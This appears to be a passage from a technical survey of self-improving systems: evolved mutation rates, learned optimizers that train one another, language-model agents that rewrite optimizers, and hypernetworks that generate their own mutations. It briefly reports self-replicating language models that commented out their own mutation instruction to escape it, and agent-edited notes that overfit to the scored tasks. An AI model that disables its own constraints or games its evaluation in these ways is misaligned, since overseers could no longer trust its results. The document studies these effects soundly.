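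If at least two genomes survive each round, raising any of a genome's meta-parameters increases its expected number of descendants. Lu and colleagues prove this by comparing two populations that receive identical noise and differ only in one genome's nth-order parameter, which is higher by a small amount δ in one population. Every fitness value is the same in both populations until generation n. At that generation, each descendant of the altered genome is fitter by exactly δ and all other genomes are unchanged, so the altered genome cannot have fewer surviving descendants than its unaltered counterpart.

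We still have to show that the change sometimes leaves the lineage with more descendants. Suppose two genomes survive each round, and the noise puts exactly two unrelated genomes above the best descendant, both by less than δ. The lineage would die out without the change, but the change moves the best descendant above both, so it survives. This outcome has positive probability, which is enough to raise the average. It requires descendants and unrelated genomes to be alive together at generation n, which cannot happen if only one genome survived an earlier round.

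The theorem gives the direction of the effect but not its size. A tenth-order parameter helps only if its lineage lasts ten generations without benefiting from it. Keeping a second survivor also does not save every lineage that starts slowly. If we added a fourth genome, (0.8, 0, 0), to the example, the best two after one update would be that genome and A, and B would be lost.

### How fast fitness grows

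Lu and colleagues simulated 2,048 genomes with two survivors per generation, over 1,024 runs. With n meta-parameters, fitness grew roughly in proportion to tⁿ, where t is the number of generations. The formula must be approximate, because even genomes with no meta-parameters improve when selection favors those whose noise happens to raise fitness. In the noise-free example, B has two meta-parameters and its fitness is exactly t²/2.

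In a self-referential version, each update also adds the last number in the list to itself, doubling it, and fitness grew exponentially. If B followed this rule, its fitness after ten updates would be 1,018 instead of 50.

The exponential growth is less impressive than it sounds, because people wrote the doubling into the update. The doubling would happen without selection, which only has to remove genomes whose last number is negative, since doubling makes that number more negative. Fitness in this world also has no upper limit. Lu and colleagues say that this exact form of self-reference is probably unsuitable for most settings, though it may make sense in other systems, such as neural networks.

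They also tested the genomes on forecasting, where x⁰ has to stay close to a moving target and faster growth is not always better. The table shows the average prediction error (lower is better) over 4,096 generations, with 1,024 survivors out of 16,384 genomes.

| Target | One meta-parameter | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| t | 0.00037 | 0.0094 | 0.050 |
| t² | 7.5 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| sin(t) | 0.0010 | 0.00094 | 0.012 |
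| sin(t sin(t)) | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.16 |

Adding orders helped on t² and on the last target, which swings back and forth at a changing speed. On the straight line, each extra order made the error much larger, and on sin(t) the error with three orders was about 12 times the error with one. Extra orders probably hurt on the straight line because it needs only a constant speed, which one meta-parameter can supply. Each additional meta-parameter adds its own noise to the speed.

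The errors should be compared only within a row, because the published figures cannot all be plain distances from the target. For t², the error without any meta-parameters is 13 million, yet by the paper's definition the target never exceeds about 1,700 in these runs.

### Schemes that run only the current best

The theorems cover lists of numbers with a fixed update, so applying them to self-modifying networks is an inference. If they carry over, the greediest form of fitness monotonic execution does not select for any self-change whose benefit arrives after the next comparison. Its networks could still become better at changing themselves by chance, but selection would not favor that improvement.

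A longer trial can replace a second survivor. If the first comparison in the example came after two updates instead of one, B would beat A by 2 to 1, and keeping only the best lineage would keep B. Improvements that take longer than the trial to appear still require more than one lineage to survive.

*Meta-Reflective Evolution Effectively Improves Production AI Systems* (2026) offers some indirect evidence. It compared rules for deciding which evolved program to modify next, with everything else held equal. Always choosing the current best scored 2.7 points below the reference on HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, and 3.6 points below it on IFBench, which tests instruction following. This is what the inference predicts, but a best-only rule also discards programs that solve different problems from the current best, and losing those would hurt even if all programs were equally good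 at producing improvements.

Both theorems also assume that selection acts on exact fitness values. Frans and Witkowski argue that large populations help partly because small fitness differences are lost to rounding in small ones. If one genome's count should fall by 7% and another's by 10%, ten copies of either drop to nine, but 10,000 copies of each drop to 9,300 and 9,000.

Noisy scores can hide much larger differences. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) tested selection among 100 skills for AI agents, generated from records of earlier runs. With realistic budgets, selection by trial runs picked the better of two skills 49.7% of the time, no better than chance. If selection cannot pick out the version that performs better now, it is unlikely to favour the one that will improve faster.

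### Digital organisms that evolved too little mutation

Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008) had already run a much harder test, in which several thousand lineages could survive side by side. Their paper, *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, used Avida, a virtual world where computer programs copy themselves and compete for space. Each of the 3,600 programs had 100 instructions, and copying errors caused mutations. A program ran faster, and so reproduced faster, if it evolved the ability to compute certain logic functions.

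They first looked for the best mutation rate by fixing it at 15 values, from 0.00001 to 10 mutations per program per generation, with 50 runs for each. After about 15,000 generations, a rate of about 4.6 had produced the highest fitness. They then let each program carry its own mutation rate and pass it on with small random changes.

The rates evolved to more than 100 times lower than the best fixed rate. Populations that started at a rate of 10 passed the best rate on the way down. Average fitness, as a power of ten relative to the ancestor, was 14.45 at the best fixed rate, 4.61 when evolving rates started high, and 1.23 when they started low.

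Clune and colleagues explain this by timing. Most mutations that have an effect are harmful and lower a lineage's fitness immediately, while the rare useful ones may take many generations to appear. At a mutation rate of 4.6, fewer than 1% of children are exact copies of their parent. A lineage that never mutates cannot adapt, but all its children are as fit as the parent.

In a test of this explanation, programs with the best mutation rate competed against identical programs that did not mutate. The non-mutating lineage drove the mutating one extinct within 40 generations in all 50 runs. In the experiments with fixed rates, the best rate had taken until about generation 230 to pull ahead of the others. The mutating lineage therefore died out long before its advantage could appear, much as B does when selection keeps one genome.

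Keeping several lineages is not enough if the losses come early and the gains come late. In Numeric Fitness World, by contrast, a mutation is as likely to raise X as to lower it, and with 1,000 children, some will almost certainly be better than their parent.

### Valleys between good solutions

The delay before a useful mutation depends on what separates one good solution from the next. Clune and colleagues controlled this in a simpler world. Each program had ten instructions of two kinds, and its fitness depended only on how many were of one kind. The number that gave high fitness changed every 300 generations. In some versions, intermediate numbers gave very low fitness, which put a fitness valley between the two good solutions.

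Without a valley, or with a narrow one, evolving mutation rates settled near the best value. With wide valleys, the best rate was higher but the evolved rates were lower, eventually by orders of magnitude. Mutating a little less helps in the short run but makes jumps across the valley rarer, which makes it safer to mutate even less.

In one set of 250 contests across a valley of width three, a lineage with the best rate, 0.24, faced one with a rate of 0.06. The low-rate lineage took over in 24 contests. When one member of the high-rate lineage started on the far side of the valley, which removed the wait for the useful mutation, the low-rate lineage never took over.

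Clune and colleagues also varied how the mutation rate mutates. In the simple world, changing the frequency of these mutations across four orders of magnitude affected how quickly the rate reached its final value, but not the value itself. In Avida's standard world, they let the rate govern its own mutation, which merges the two levels. The rates still came out too low, although the paper gives no figures for that variant.

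Mutation rates in optimization software behave the same way. Kumar, Miikkulainen and colleagues (2022), in *Effective Mutation Rate Adaptation through Group Elite Selection*, found that self-adapting rates worked on smooth test functions but shrank too far on rugged ones. They fixed this by scoring each mutation rate on the best fitness change it produces in a group of children. Suppose four children differ from their parents in fitness by −3, −2, −2 and +1. The average is −1.5, so not mutating looks better, but the best child is an improvement that selection can keep.

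The repaired method beat the other practical methods on nearly all the test functions, and its mutation rates stayed close to the best long-term rate that a search with foresight could find. But it brings back a separate level designed by people, in which the mutation rates form their own population with their own rule for survival, and a fixed number controls how they mutate.

### When the environment keeps changing

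Most of the favourable evidence comes from changing environments. In another experiment by Frans and Witkowski, fitness is positive only inside small squares on a grid, and the values of the squares reshuffle every ten generations. Each genome has a position and 16 numbers that determine how far its children land from it. The population evolved to place children either where the parent was or 9 to 10 steps away, the distance to the neighbouring squares. When the values never changed, the population evolved to mutate as little as possible.

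They also evolved controllers for a simulated robot arm whose goal moved every 50 generations, then gave the arm a new goal. After 50 generations on this goal, average fitness (0 is best) was −2.97 for controllers from the population version and −34.6 for those from the greedy version. But the best controller evolved from scratch scored −2.24, better than the population's best of −2.96. The population had evolved to produce reliable children, but it explored less.

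A proof in *Self-adaptation of Mutation Rates in Non-elitist Populations* (Dang and Lehre, 2016) agrees with the grid experiment. It concerns populations that do not automatically preserve the best solution found so far, on a problem that needs a high mutation rate in one region and a low one in another. Self-adapting rates solve the problem efficiently, while a single fixed rate or a random mixture of the high and low rates fails. Because the problem was built to show a difference between the methods, the proof does not show that self-adaptation usually succeeds.

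*Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change* (Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues, 2024) also used Avida, with two environments that rewarded some tasks and penalised others. The mutation rate started at 0.001 per instruction and ended at about 0.0009 when the environment switched roughly every 30 generations, and at about 0.000007 when it never switched. Programs from the switching environment later acquired a median of 42 tasks in a new environment, compared with 30 for their ancestor. Transplanting the evolved mutation rates into other programs reproduced the differences between groups, so the rates caused those differences.

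The final rate still depended on the starting rate. From a start of 0.0001, the switching populations reached only about 0.0002, a fifth of the other value, after about 30,000 generations. Selection was better at keeping a useful rate from collapsing than at finding one. Clune and colleagues also report that rates stayed too low when they varied the rewarded functions over time, so change alone doesn't guarantee a suitable rate.

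Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of test world. Petak, Frati and colleagues (2025), in *The variability of evolvability*, evolved simulated gene networks under 105 different pairs of alternating goals. Alternation consistently raised average fitness, but it raised the best fitness reached for some pairs and lowered it for others. For only some pairs, populations evolved so that a few mutations could switch them from one goal to the other. A result for or against selection for evolvability in one toy world may therefore not hold in another.

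The strongest example in living cells used selection between lineages as well as between individuals. In *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025) made lineages of bacteria switch repeatedly between two forms by mutation for up to three years. A lineage that failed to produce the required form in time died, and a successful one replaced it.

In one of four populations, a short stretch of DNA in a gene that controls the switch evolved to mutate about 10,000 times as fast as before, while the overall mutation rate stayed the same. Two others evolved overall mutation rates at least 300 times higher because their DNA repair was damaged, and the fourth died out. The experimenters chose the two forms, the deadline and the rule for replacing failed lineages. Without that rule, all four populations would have died out early.

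## Learned optimizers that train one another

In the toy populations, one or a few numbers control how a lineage improves. A learned optimizer uses a neural network instead. It replaces an update rule that people would normally write, such as Adam, but it has its own weights, so something has to train it. In 2021 a group at Google had ten learned optimizers train one another.

### A network that computes weight updates

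Adam keeps running averages of each weight's recent slopes and of their squares, and works out the step from the two. A learned optimizer takes similar numbers as inputs and outputs the step. Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2020), in *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute*, used the rule

new w = old w + exp(a) × b

where a small network outputs a and b for each weight w. With b = 2, an a of −3 gives a step of about 0.1, and an a of 0 gives a step of 2. The same small network handles every weight, so it can train models of any size. A recurrent network also looks at each block of weights as a whole and passes information to the small network.

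An outer loop adjusts the learned optimizer's weights, which are called meta-parameters. Metz and colleagues scored the optimizer on about 6,000 small tasks, from language modelling to simple test functions. The score was the validation loss (the error on examples that the model does not train on), averaged over training.

Training on this score seems to have biased the learned optimizer towards small weights. On the test function ½(x − y)², every point with x = y is a minimum. Adam went to the nearest minimum, but the learned optimizer also moved along the line x = y towards (0, 0). Small weights often help a network perform well on new examples, which the score rewarded.

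To improve the optimizer, the outer loop needs the slope of the score with respect to the meta-parameters. Calculating it by differentiating through hundreds of training steps gives very unstable results. Metz and colleagues instead used evolution strategies, which move the meta-parameters a little in a random direction and in its opposite, then compare the scores.

The one-weight network shows how this works if the learning rate α is the only meta-parameter. From w = 1, one step with α = 0.06 gives a loss of 9.73, and one step with α = 0.04 gives 16.65. Dividing the difference in loss by 0.02 gives a slope of about −346 at α = 0.05, so a larger α would lower the loss. With thousands of meta-parameters, each comparison measures the slope in only one random direction, so Metz and colleagues spread the comparisons over 1,024 machines and averaged the results.

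An estimated slope does not determine how far to move, so the outer loop also needs an optimizer. Metz and colleagues first used Adam, then replaced it with a learned optimizer they had already trained. For the first 10,000 outer steps, it trained new, randomly initialized learned optimizers about as well as Adam did. After that the results got worse, probably because the optimizer had learned on training runs of 10,000 steps.

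They compared this to the first time a compiler can compile its own source code. The comparison is fair, even in that another tool, here Adam, had to build the first version.

### Ten random optimizers

Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers*, took Adam out of the process altogether. They started with ten learned optimizers with random weights and arranged the training in three layers:

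1. In the base layer, a learned optimizer trains ordinary models, such as image classifiers and small language models.
2. In the middle layer, another learned optimizer from the ten updates the weights of the first one, so that it trains those models better.
3. In the top layer, population-based training decides which optimizer does the updating in the middle layer.

Population-based training runs several versions in parallel and periodically replaces a worse version with a copy of a better one. About every three hours, the procedure picked two of the ten versions at random and compared them on 100 tasks. It then copied the better version's weights, and the optimizer that was training it, to the worse version.

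Suppose C is training A, D is training B, and A wins the comparison. A copy of A then replaces B, with C as its trainer. Another randomly chosen member has a 50% chance of replacing C as the copy's trainer. The procedure also has a 10% chance of redrawing the number of training steps before each slope estimate from 200, 300, 400 or 800.

The comparison measures A's performance, not C's, but C spreads when A does well. A trainer that ruins the optimizer it is training is replaced along with it. Selection can therefore favour good trainers, for the same reason it can favour faster improvement in a toy population.

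Selection probably contributed less than the middle layer. If only one pair met every three hours, the experiment had about 80 comparisons, very few for tuning thousands of weights. The middle layer's updates came far more often and used an estimated slope.

The experiment ran for ten days on 500,000 processor cores. At first the optimizers diverged or learned slowly, because random networks were doing all the training. After several days they performed about as well as Adam with one learning rate for every task. By the end they beat Adam even when Metz and colleagues tuned its learning rate separately for each task.

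Adam with a tuned learning rate is a strong baseline, but the comparison used tasks from the training distribution, so it does not show that the optimizers would beat Adam on other kinds of task. The tuning covered only the learning rate, which stayed fixed during each run, while people who train large models usually lower it as training goes on.

### Why progress sped up

Progress was much faster late in the experiment than early on. Metz and colleagues attribute this to a feedback loop in which better optimizers are also better at improving optimizers.

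Improvements can compound when learned optimizers train one another. Suppose an optimizer starts at speed 1, and in each round its trainer adds a tenth of the trainer's own speed to it. If the trainer stays at speed 1, the optimizer reaches speed 6 after 50 rounds. If the trainer is always as fast as the optimizer, the optimizer's speed grows by 10% per round and reaches 117. Real optimizers must eventually level off, because no optimizer can push a loss below its minimum.

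The acceleration on its own is weak evidence for the loop, because networks often learn slowly at first and then quickly even when the learning rule never changes. A run with the same population and Adam in the middle layer would show how much the self-training added, but Metz and colleagues don't report one. Their 2020 result suggests that a finished learned optimizer does about as well as Adam in that role. So the experiment shows that random optimizers can train one another to perform well, but not that this is faster than using Adam.

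They write that no part of the process used a hand-designed optimizer. This is true of the rule that turns slopes into weight changes, but people still supplied the tasks, the score, the method for estimating slopes and the architecture of the learned optimizers. People also wrote the population procedure, including its three-hour interval and its 50% and 10% chances, and the optimizers could not change any of it.

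### VeLO's attempts to train its own kind

A year later, the same line of work produced VeLO, which Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) trained with about 4,000 TPU-months of computation (a TPU is Google's chip for neural networks). VeLO needs no tuning. On about half of 83 benchmark tasks, Adam with a tuned learning rate needed more than four times as many steps to reach the same loss.

VeLO was scored only on the loss at the very end of training. As a result, when it trains a model, the loss sometimes stays flat for part of the run, or even rises, and comes down late.

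Metz and colleagues then tested whether a finished VeLO could train new learned optimizers, as in the 2020 experiment. These tests had no population.

| What VeLO trained | Result |
|---|---|
| Three small learned optimizers, each for one task | Matched or beat Adam on two, diverged on one |
| A small per-weight network, on four tiny image tasks | Matched Adam with a tuned learning rate |
| VeLO's own architecture, on the same four tasks | Diverged; stable with four times the batch size, but behind Adam |
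| VeLO's own architecture, on the full set of tasks | Diverged quickly |
| The 2020 architecture, on the full set of tasks | Kept improving |

The VeLO paper concludes that self-improving optimizers are "currently out of reach" and gives two reasons. The first is that training an optimizer is too different from the tasks VeLO learned on. Those tasks included some learned optimizers, but evidently too few. The second is that learned optimizers tend to become unstable.

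The fourfold batch size helped because it made the slope estimates less noisy. VeLO's architecture may also be unusually hard to train. One network outputs the weights of another, so the two multiply, and a small error in the first can become a large error in the updates. This would fit the last two rows of the table, where VeLO could train the simpler 2020 design but not its own.

The failures are stronger evidence against a single optimizer that reproduces itself than against the 2021 scheme, where an optimizer that diverged would lose its next comparison and a better one would replace it. However, Metz and colleagues considered the 2021 optimizers too unreliable to be the only ones used for such training. They also say that the large tests took too much compute to study carefully.

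### Cheaper optimizers, with Adam still in the outer loop

Since then, the compute needed to train a learned optimizer has dropped greatly. In *Celo2*, Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) trained one in 4.5 GPU-hours on four image tasks with 8 × 8 pixel pictures. VeLO did not work on models with more than about 600 million weights, but this optimizer stayed stable on a language model with 1.3 billion weights and performed better there than tuned AdamW, a common variant of Adam.

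Part of the gain came from giving the optimizer less to control. VeLO sets its own step sizes and changes them during training. In Celo2, the network determines only the update before a fixed rescaling, and the learning rate is again a meta-parameter that people choose. Moudgil and colleagues tried seven rates per task in their tests.

*Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (Huang, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) addresses failures that appear late in long training runs. Each bad update affects all later ones, so errors accumulate, but most practice runs start from scratch and spend much of their time on the easy early steps. The researchers save the point in a run where the loss was lowest and start many later runs from there.

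This made the practice harder and at first less stable. For stability, the learned optimizer begins by imitating a hand-designed one, either AdamW or Muon, a newer optimizer for weight matrices. The weight on imitation then falls to zero so the learned optimizer can go beyond the one it imitated. The best version took less than seven GPU-hours to train. It beat tuned AdamW and Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters, but Muon was still best at 1.3 billion.

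In this work, AdamW also makes the outer-loop updates, with a learning rate that people searched for. *Celo* (2025) and *GradMetaNet* (2025), two other recent learned optimizers, use Adam or AdamW in their outer loops too. As of October 2026, no learned optimizer seems to have trained itself reliably.

There is now less reason to want a learned optimizer for the outer loop, because speeding up that loop saves little when the whole job takes seven hours. The short training time also makes the missing control practical. Researchers could train one population with its own members in the middle layer and another with Adam, then compare them on new tasks. The self-trained population would have a reasonable chance of matching the other, because the four tiny image tasks now in use closely resemble those on which VeLO matched Adam when training a small per-weight network.

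### Language models that rewrite optimizers

*RSI-Opt* (Lu, Sun and Lin, 2026) measures how much the choice of tasks matters, using a different approach in which the optimizer is ordinary code that a language model edits. An agent running on Claude Opus 5.5 can rewrite the optimizer at up to 20 points during a training run. Between runs, a second agent running on the same model edits the instructions, notes and code library that the first agent starts with. An archive keeps every valid version, and versions with higher scores are more likely to be the starting point for the next edit.

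The score is the number of standard deviations by which a result beats the original training recipe, averaged over tasks. Only the three training tasks, not the three new ones, guided the editing.

| | Fixed instructions | After generation 1 | After generation 3 | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training tasks | 10.48 | 11.49 | 13.91 | 14.33 |
| New machine-learning tasks | 8.71 | 9.75 | 7.51 | 8.23 |

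The score on the training tasks rose at every checkpoint, while the score on the new tasks peaked after one generation and ended below where it began. Early versions of the notes contained general advice, such as lowering the learning rate towards the end. Later versions increasingly recorded recipes for the three training tasks. The final notes did help another model, GPT-5.5, whose average score over six new tasks (the three new tasks above and three physics problems) rose from −0.36 to 3.11.

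The 2021 population could have specialized in the same way, though its much larger set of tasks makes this less likely. RSI-Opt also keeps the language model's weights, the second agent's instructions and the scoring rule fixed, so the procedure that makes the improvements does not improve.

### Evolution strategies that learn to search

The optimizers described so far all use gradients. An evolution strategy can work as an optimizer by itself, using only scores. It keeps a best guess and a spread for each number it is searching over, draws candidates around the guess, scores them, and moves the guess and the spread towards the better ones. People usually write the rule for this update.

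In *Discovering Evolution Strategies via Meta-Black-Box Optimization* (2022), Robert Lange and colleagues replaced an evolution strategy's update rule with a small attention network. They trained the network with CMA-ES, a standard evolution strategy, in the outer loop. They also report that a randomly initialized learned strategy can take over the outer loop and train its own weights, which makes it the evolutionary counterpart of the 2021 population.

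In *Evolution Transformer*, Lange, Tian and Tang (2024) used a larger network, with about 300,000 weights, that bases each step on a record of the preceding ones. They usually trained it to imitate an existing strategy. As the strategy solved simple test problems, the network learned to predict each change the strategy made to its guess and spread.

They then removed the teacher and let the network learn from altered copies of itself. Each round has four steps:

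1. Make 64 copies of the network and add a little random noise to the weights of each.
2. Let every copy search for good solutions to the same problems, drawn from five standard test functions.
3. Keep only the search that reached the best result.
4. Change the original network by one step of gradient descent, so that it would search more like that copy did.

Starting from random weights, the network soon did better than chance on the test functions. It could also find working weights for small networks that balance a pole or classify handwritten digits, although it had trained on neither task. On a third task, swinging up a pendulum, it improved at first and then got worse. The same happened at both noise levels that Lange and colleagues tried, as shown in learning curves averaged over three runs.

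They describe the method as needing neither a teacher nor a meta-optimizer, but it does need random noise of a chosen size, a rule for keeping the best of 64, and gradient descent. Together these amount to hill climbing with an imitation step in place of copying. The network finds its own examples through search, but gradient descent computes the changes to its weights. The 2021 population went further in this respect, because its learned optimizers computed each other's changes.

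Scoring the network only on the test functions may explain the trouble with the pendulum. In another experiment in the same paper, Lange and colleagues took a network trained by imitation and used a standard evolution strategy to improve its weights on the test functions. Its scores on those functions rose quickly, but its performance on the neural-network tasks fell sharply. Lange and colleagues themselves suspect that the self-training jumps between local optima, and say that making it stable will require a better theory of how the noise and the imitation interact.

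## Hypernetworks that produce their own mutations

The learned optimizers of 2021 replaced the hand-written rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Evolution doesn't need gradients, but it does need mutations, which normally come from a random number generator outside the network, with a spread that people choose. *Hypernetworks That Evolve Themselves* (Pedersen, Plantec and colleagues, 2025) moved most of that generator into the network. Each network in the population produces the random changes that turn a copy of itself into a child. The child also inherits a slightly altered version of the weights that determine how large the changes it makes to its own children will be.

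### Networks that output weights

A hypernetwork is a neural network that outputs the weights of another network. The slow net of 1991, which computes changes to a fast net, is an early relative. The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023) traces the idea to Schmidhuber's papers from that period. People usually train a hypernetwork by gradient descent. It outputs weights, the other network runs with them, and the error gradient passes back through both networks.

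*Graph HyperNetworks for Neural Architecture Search* (2018) introduced a hypernetwork that can generate weights for networks of many shapes. Its input is a graph of the target network, with a node for each operation and a line wherever one operation feeds another. Each node starts with a list of numbers representing its kind of operation. Neighbouring nodes then exchange information along the lines, so that each list reflects the node's place in the whole network, and a final layer turns the lists into weights. The purpose was to compare many designs without training each one separately.

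Such a hypernetwork can also take its own graph as input, which raises the question of whether it could write its own weights.

### Neural network quines

A quine is a program that prints its own source code. *Neural Network Quine* (Chang and Lipson, 2018) presents a neural version. A network has far more weights than outputs, so the quine takes the position of one weight as input and outputs that weight's value. Recovering the whole network takes 20,100 queries.

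The input is a list of 20,100 numbers, all 0 except for a 1 at the position in question. Connecting this list to 100 hidden units takes about two million connections. If the quine had to reproduce those too, each would need its own position in the list, and the longer list would need still more connections. Chang and Lipson fixed these connections at random values, which the quine does not have to reproduce.

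Gradient descent on the squared copying errors reduced the typical error per weight from 0.067 to 0.040. Replacing every weight with the network's own prediction of it, then running a round of gradient descent, reduced the error to 0.0065 after ten repeats of both steps. The replacement step alone shrank all the weights to zero, leaving a useless network that is a perfect quine because it outputs zeros.

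Chang and Lipson then trained a quine both to copy itself and to classify handwritten digits. It reached 90.41% accuracy on the digits, compared with 96.33% for an identical network trained only to classify. As training went on, the quine got better at classifying digits and worse at copying itself. This conflict may not be general, since Gabor, Illium and colleagues (2021) report in *Self-Replication Goals* that a second task can stabilise self-replication.

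Small copying errors matter more when each copy makes the next one. Suppose a parent's weight is off by 0.01 and each child's error is 1.2 times its parent's. The error is about 0.06 after 10 generations and about 2.4 after 30. If each child's error were half its parent's, it would practically vanish within 10 generations. Pedersen and colleagues describe errors growing in quines, which become "infertile" after some generations as imperfect copying destroys their ability to do the task.

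Randazzo, Versari and Mordvintsev proposed a remedy in 2021. They trained networks so that a slightly disturbed parent still produces a child close to the undisturbed original, and they passed some weights to the child unchanged. Randazzo (2023), in a signed review of a related paper, calls neural quines "inherently divergent" without some fixed structure and noisy training of this kind. The remedy also limits what can evolve, because a child that always returns to the original carries no lasting mutation. Randazzo's networks could vary within the range they had trained on. In his example, they produced flowers in endlessly many colours but never anything other than flowers.

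### Two output modules

In Pedersen and colleagues' method, ordinary code copies the parent exactly and the parent only outputs changes to add to the copy, so copying errors cannot build up over generations. *Self-Replicating Neural Programs* (2021) objects that quines are hardly true self-replicators, because they depend on outside machinery for copying and training. The objection also applies to these hypernetworks, at least for copying, though they still produce their own mutations.

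Each hypernetwork has two output modules, which share the part that processes the graph. One is deterministic and generates the weights of a policy network, a small network that controls an agent in a simulated task. The other is random and generates the changes to a copy of the hypernetwork.

The random module needs an output layer large enough to change every weight in the hypernetwork, but such a layer would have more weights than it has outputs. Like Chang and Lipson, Pedersen and colleagues gave this layer fixed random weights, so the hypernetwork doesn't need to change them.

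In the pole-balancing task, the largest block of the policy network has 128 weights. If the deterministic module turns 32 numbers into those 128 weights, its output layer has 32 × 128 = 4,096 weights. The random module must then be able to output 4,096 changes, and if it also starts from 32 numbers, its fixed layer has about 131,000 weights. So thousands of weights encode a policy with only about 200, whereas hypernetworks are often smaller than the networks they generate.

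### From parent to selected offspring

In the pole-balancing task the population has 30 hypernetworks, and one generation goes as follows:

1. The ten best hypernetworks from the previous generation survive, and each makes two exact copies of itself.
2. The parent processes its own graph and produces a set of random changes for each copy. Adding them to the copy's weights creates a child.
3. All 30 hypernetworks, parents and children, write a policy network, which attempts the task.
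4. The ten with the highest scores become the next parents.

In the second step, the hypernetwork computes a set of standard deviations for each node and uses them to draw a short list of random numbers from distributions with mean zero. The fixed layer turns this list into one proposed change for each weight, clipped to the range from −0.1 to 0.1. The hypernetwork then multiplies the changes by a mutation rate between 0 and 1, which it also computes for that node.

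Take a node with three weights, 1.50, −0.30 and 0.80. Suppose two draws from distributions with standard deviations 1.0 and 0.5 give 0.8 and −0.3. A fixed layer with rows (0.1, 0.2), (−0.05, 0.1) and (0.2, −0.1) turns these draws into 0.02, −0.07 and 0.19, and the limit reduces the last to 0.1. With a mutation rate of 0.6, the changes are 0.012, −0.042 and 0.060, so the child's weights are 1.512, −0.342 and 0.860. With a rate of 0.01, no weight would change by more than 0.001.

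The weights that compute the standard deviations and mutation rates change in the same way, which makes the system self-referential. A child with higher mutation rates will produce children that differ more from it.

This self-reference is narrower than that of the 2022 weight matrix. The changes average zero, so the hypernetwork influences how widely its children vary but not the average direction of their changes. The fixed layer also limits which changes are possible. If the random list has 32 numbers, the generated changes to a node are combinations of 32 fixed patterns, however many weights the node has. The hypernetwork also never receives its score. Its only input when it makes a child is its own graph, which is always the same, so it cannot increase its mutations after a bad result. Mutation can increase in response to bad results only through selection, which can favour relatives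 that already mutate more. The scheme is therefore a richer version of the single number R in Numeric Fitness World, with a separate setting for each part of the network.

### Noise that the network cannot switch off

In Avida, selection drove mutation rates far too low. Pedersen and colleagues added two safeguards against this. The hypernetwork computes five mutation rates for each node and uses the highest, so all five must fall before variation stops. The program also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to every change after multiplying it by the mutation rate, so a lineage whose rates have dropped to zero still changes slightly and its rates can rise again.

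*Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) shows what can happen without such noise. Its networks are tiny language models with 10,761 weights each. Each model writes a program that copies the model's weights, mutates the copy and saves it as the model's child. The text it writes also contains a table that controls an agent in a simple game, and the agent's score determines how often the model reproduces.

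Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates. At the highest rate, most of them died out because mutations damaged the copying program faster than selection could remove the damage. Twelve survived because they stopped mutating. In all twelve, nearly every working model wrote two characters that turned the rest of the mutation instruction into a comment, which the computer ignores. Their children were perfect copies. At the lower rates, the agents improved from 50% to between 57% and 60% on average and then stalled.

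Hintze also tried giving every child identical to its parent a fitness of zero. All 80 populations with this rule died out. Some melted down, and in others too few children differed from their parents. The hypernetworks are safer because outside code does the copying, so no mutation can break the copying process. People also set a minimum noise level that the network cannot lower.

That minimum noise is small. The weights that set a mutation rate take 32 numbers as input. If those numbers are around 1 in size, the constant noise changes the rate about as much as moving it from 0.010 to 0.01006 in one generation. Climbing back to 0.1 by noise alone would take a very long time, so when a population recovers within a few generations, some of its members probably still had moderate rates.

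### Controls that reverse

The main test uses CartPole, the pole-balancing task from fitness monotonic execution, with 500 steps as the perfect score. At generation 600 the controls reverse, so the action that pushed the cart left now pushes it right. At generation 1,000 they switch back, and the run ends at generation 1,500. The agent's inputs do not indicate that the controls have reversed.

In all ten runs, the best hypernetwork returned to a perfect score after both switches, usually within a few generations. The average distance between the weights of two hypernetworks in the population peaked early in each run and again soon after each switch.

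Pedersen and colleagues compared this with five methods that evolve the policy's weights directly:

- CMA-ES and OpenES, two evolution strategies
- a simple genetic algorithm whose mutation rate decays over time
- a method in which each solution carries its own mutation rate
- the group elite method of Kumar and colleagues, in which the mutation rates form a population of their own

All five methods found good policies before the first switch, but few of their runs recovered fully from both switches. OpenES scored nearly perfectly at the end only because the original controls had returned. Its scores were still very low just before the second switch, so it seems to have kept its first solution throughout. Coward and colleagues point out that methods with self-adapting rates still depend on a preset rate for mutating those rates. The hypernetworks also use preset values for the constant noise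 and the limits.

LunarLander-Switch is a harder version of the same test. An agent lands a small rocket by choosing among four actions, and the switches reverse the order of the four outputs. A score above 200 counts as a success. With a population of 300, the hypernetworks recovered quickly in all three runs, and the peaks in variation after the switches were clearer than on CartPole. Pedersen and colleagues did not test the other methods on this task.

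In Ant-v5, a simulated four-legged robot learns to walk, and the task stays the same throughout. The best scores passed 2,000 within 1,000 generations, out of a possible 4,000 or so. Every run first got stuck near 1,000, the score for standing still without falling. Scores were still rising at the end, so a longer run might have done better. Pedersen and colleagues used different settings here, with one mutation rate per node instead of five and a limit of 1 instead of 0.1 on each proposed change. They don't report the number of runs or compare the scheme with any other method. The result shows that the scheme can handle a harder control problem, but it doesn't establish good performance.

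### Where the gain comes from

The hypernetworks recovered in all ten runs, while the other methods rarely did, and this difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Its cause is much less clear, because the hypernetworks differ from the other methods both in producing their own mutations and in encoding the policy indirectly.

The indirect encoding could matter a great deal when controls reverse. In a policy with 32 hidden units and two outputs, reversing the actions means swapping the two sets of output weights, so 64 numbers have to change together. A method that mutates each weight separately will rarely do this. A hypernetwork generates all 64 from the same short list of numbers, so a change in that list, or in the layer that reads it, can alter them in a coordinated way.

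The group elite method's populations varied far more than any others, yet they did not recover consistently. This suggests that the kind of change mattered, not just the amount. But the random module also produces coordinated changes, through its fixed layer, so this result does not settle the question.

Two controls would help show whether the gain comes from the encoding or from the self-produced mutations. One would keep the deterministic module and mutate the hypernetwork with ordinary random noise of constant size. If the hypernetwork recovered just as quickly, the encoding would explain the gain. The other would let a network produce mutations for a policy whose weights it stores directly. Pedersen and colleagues report neither control.

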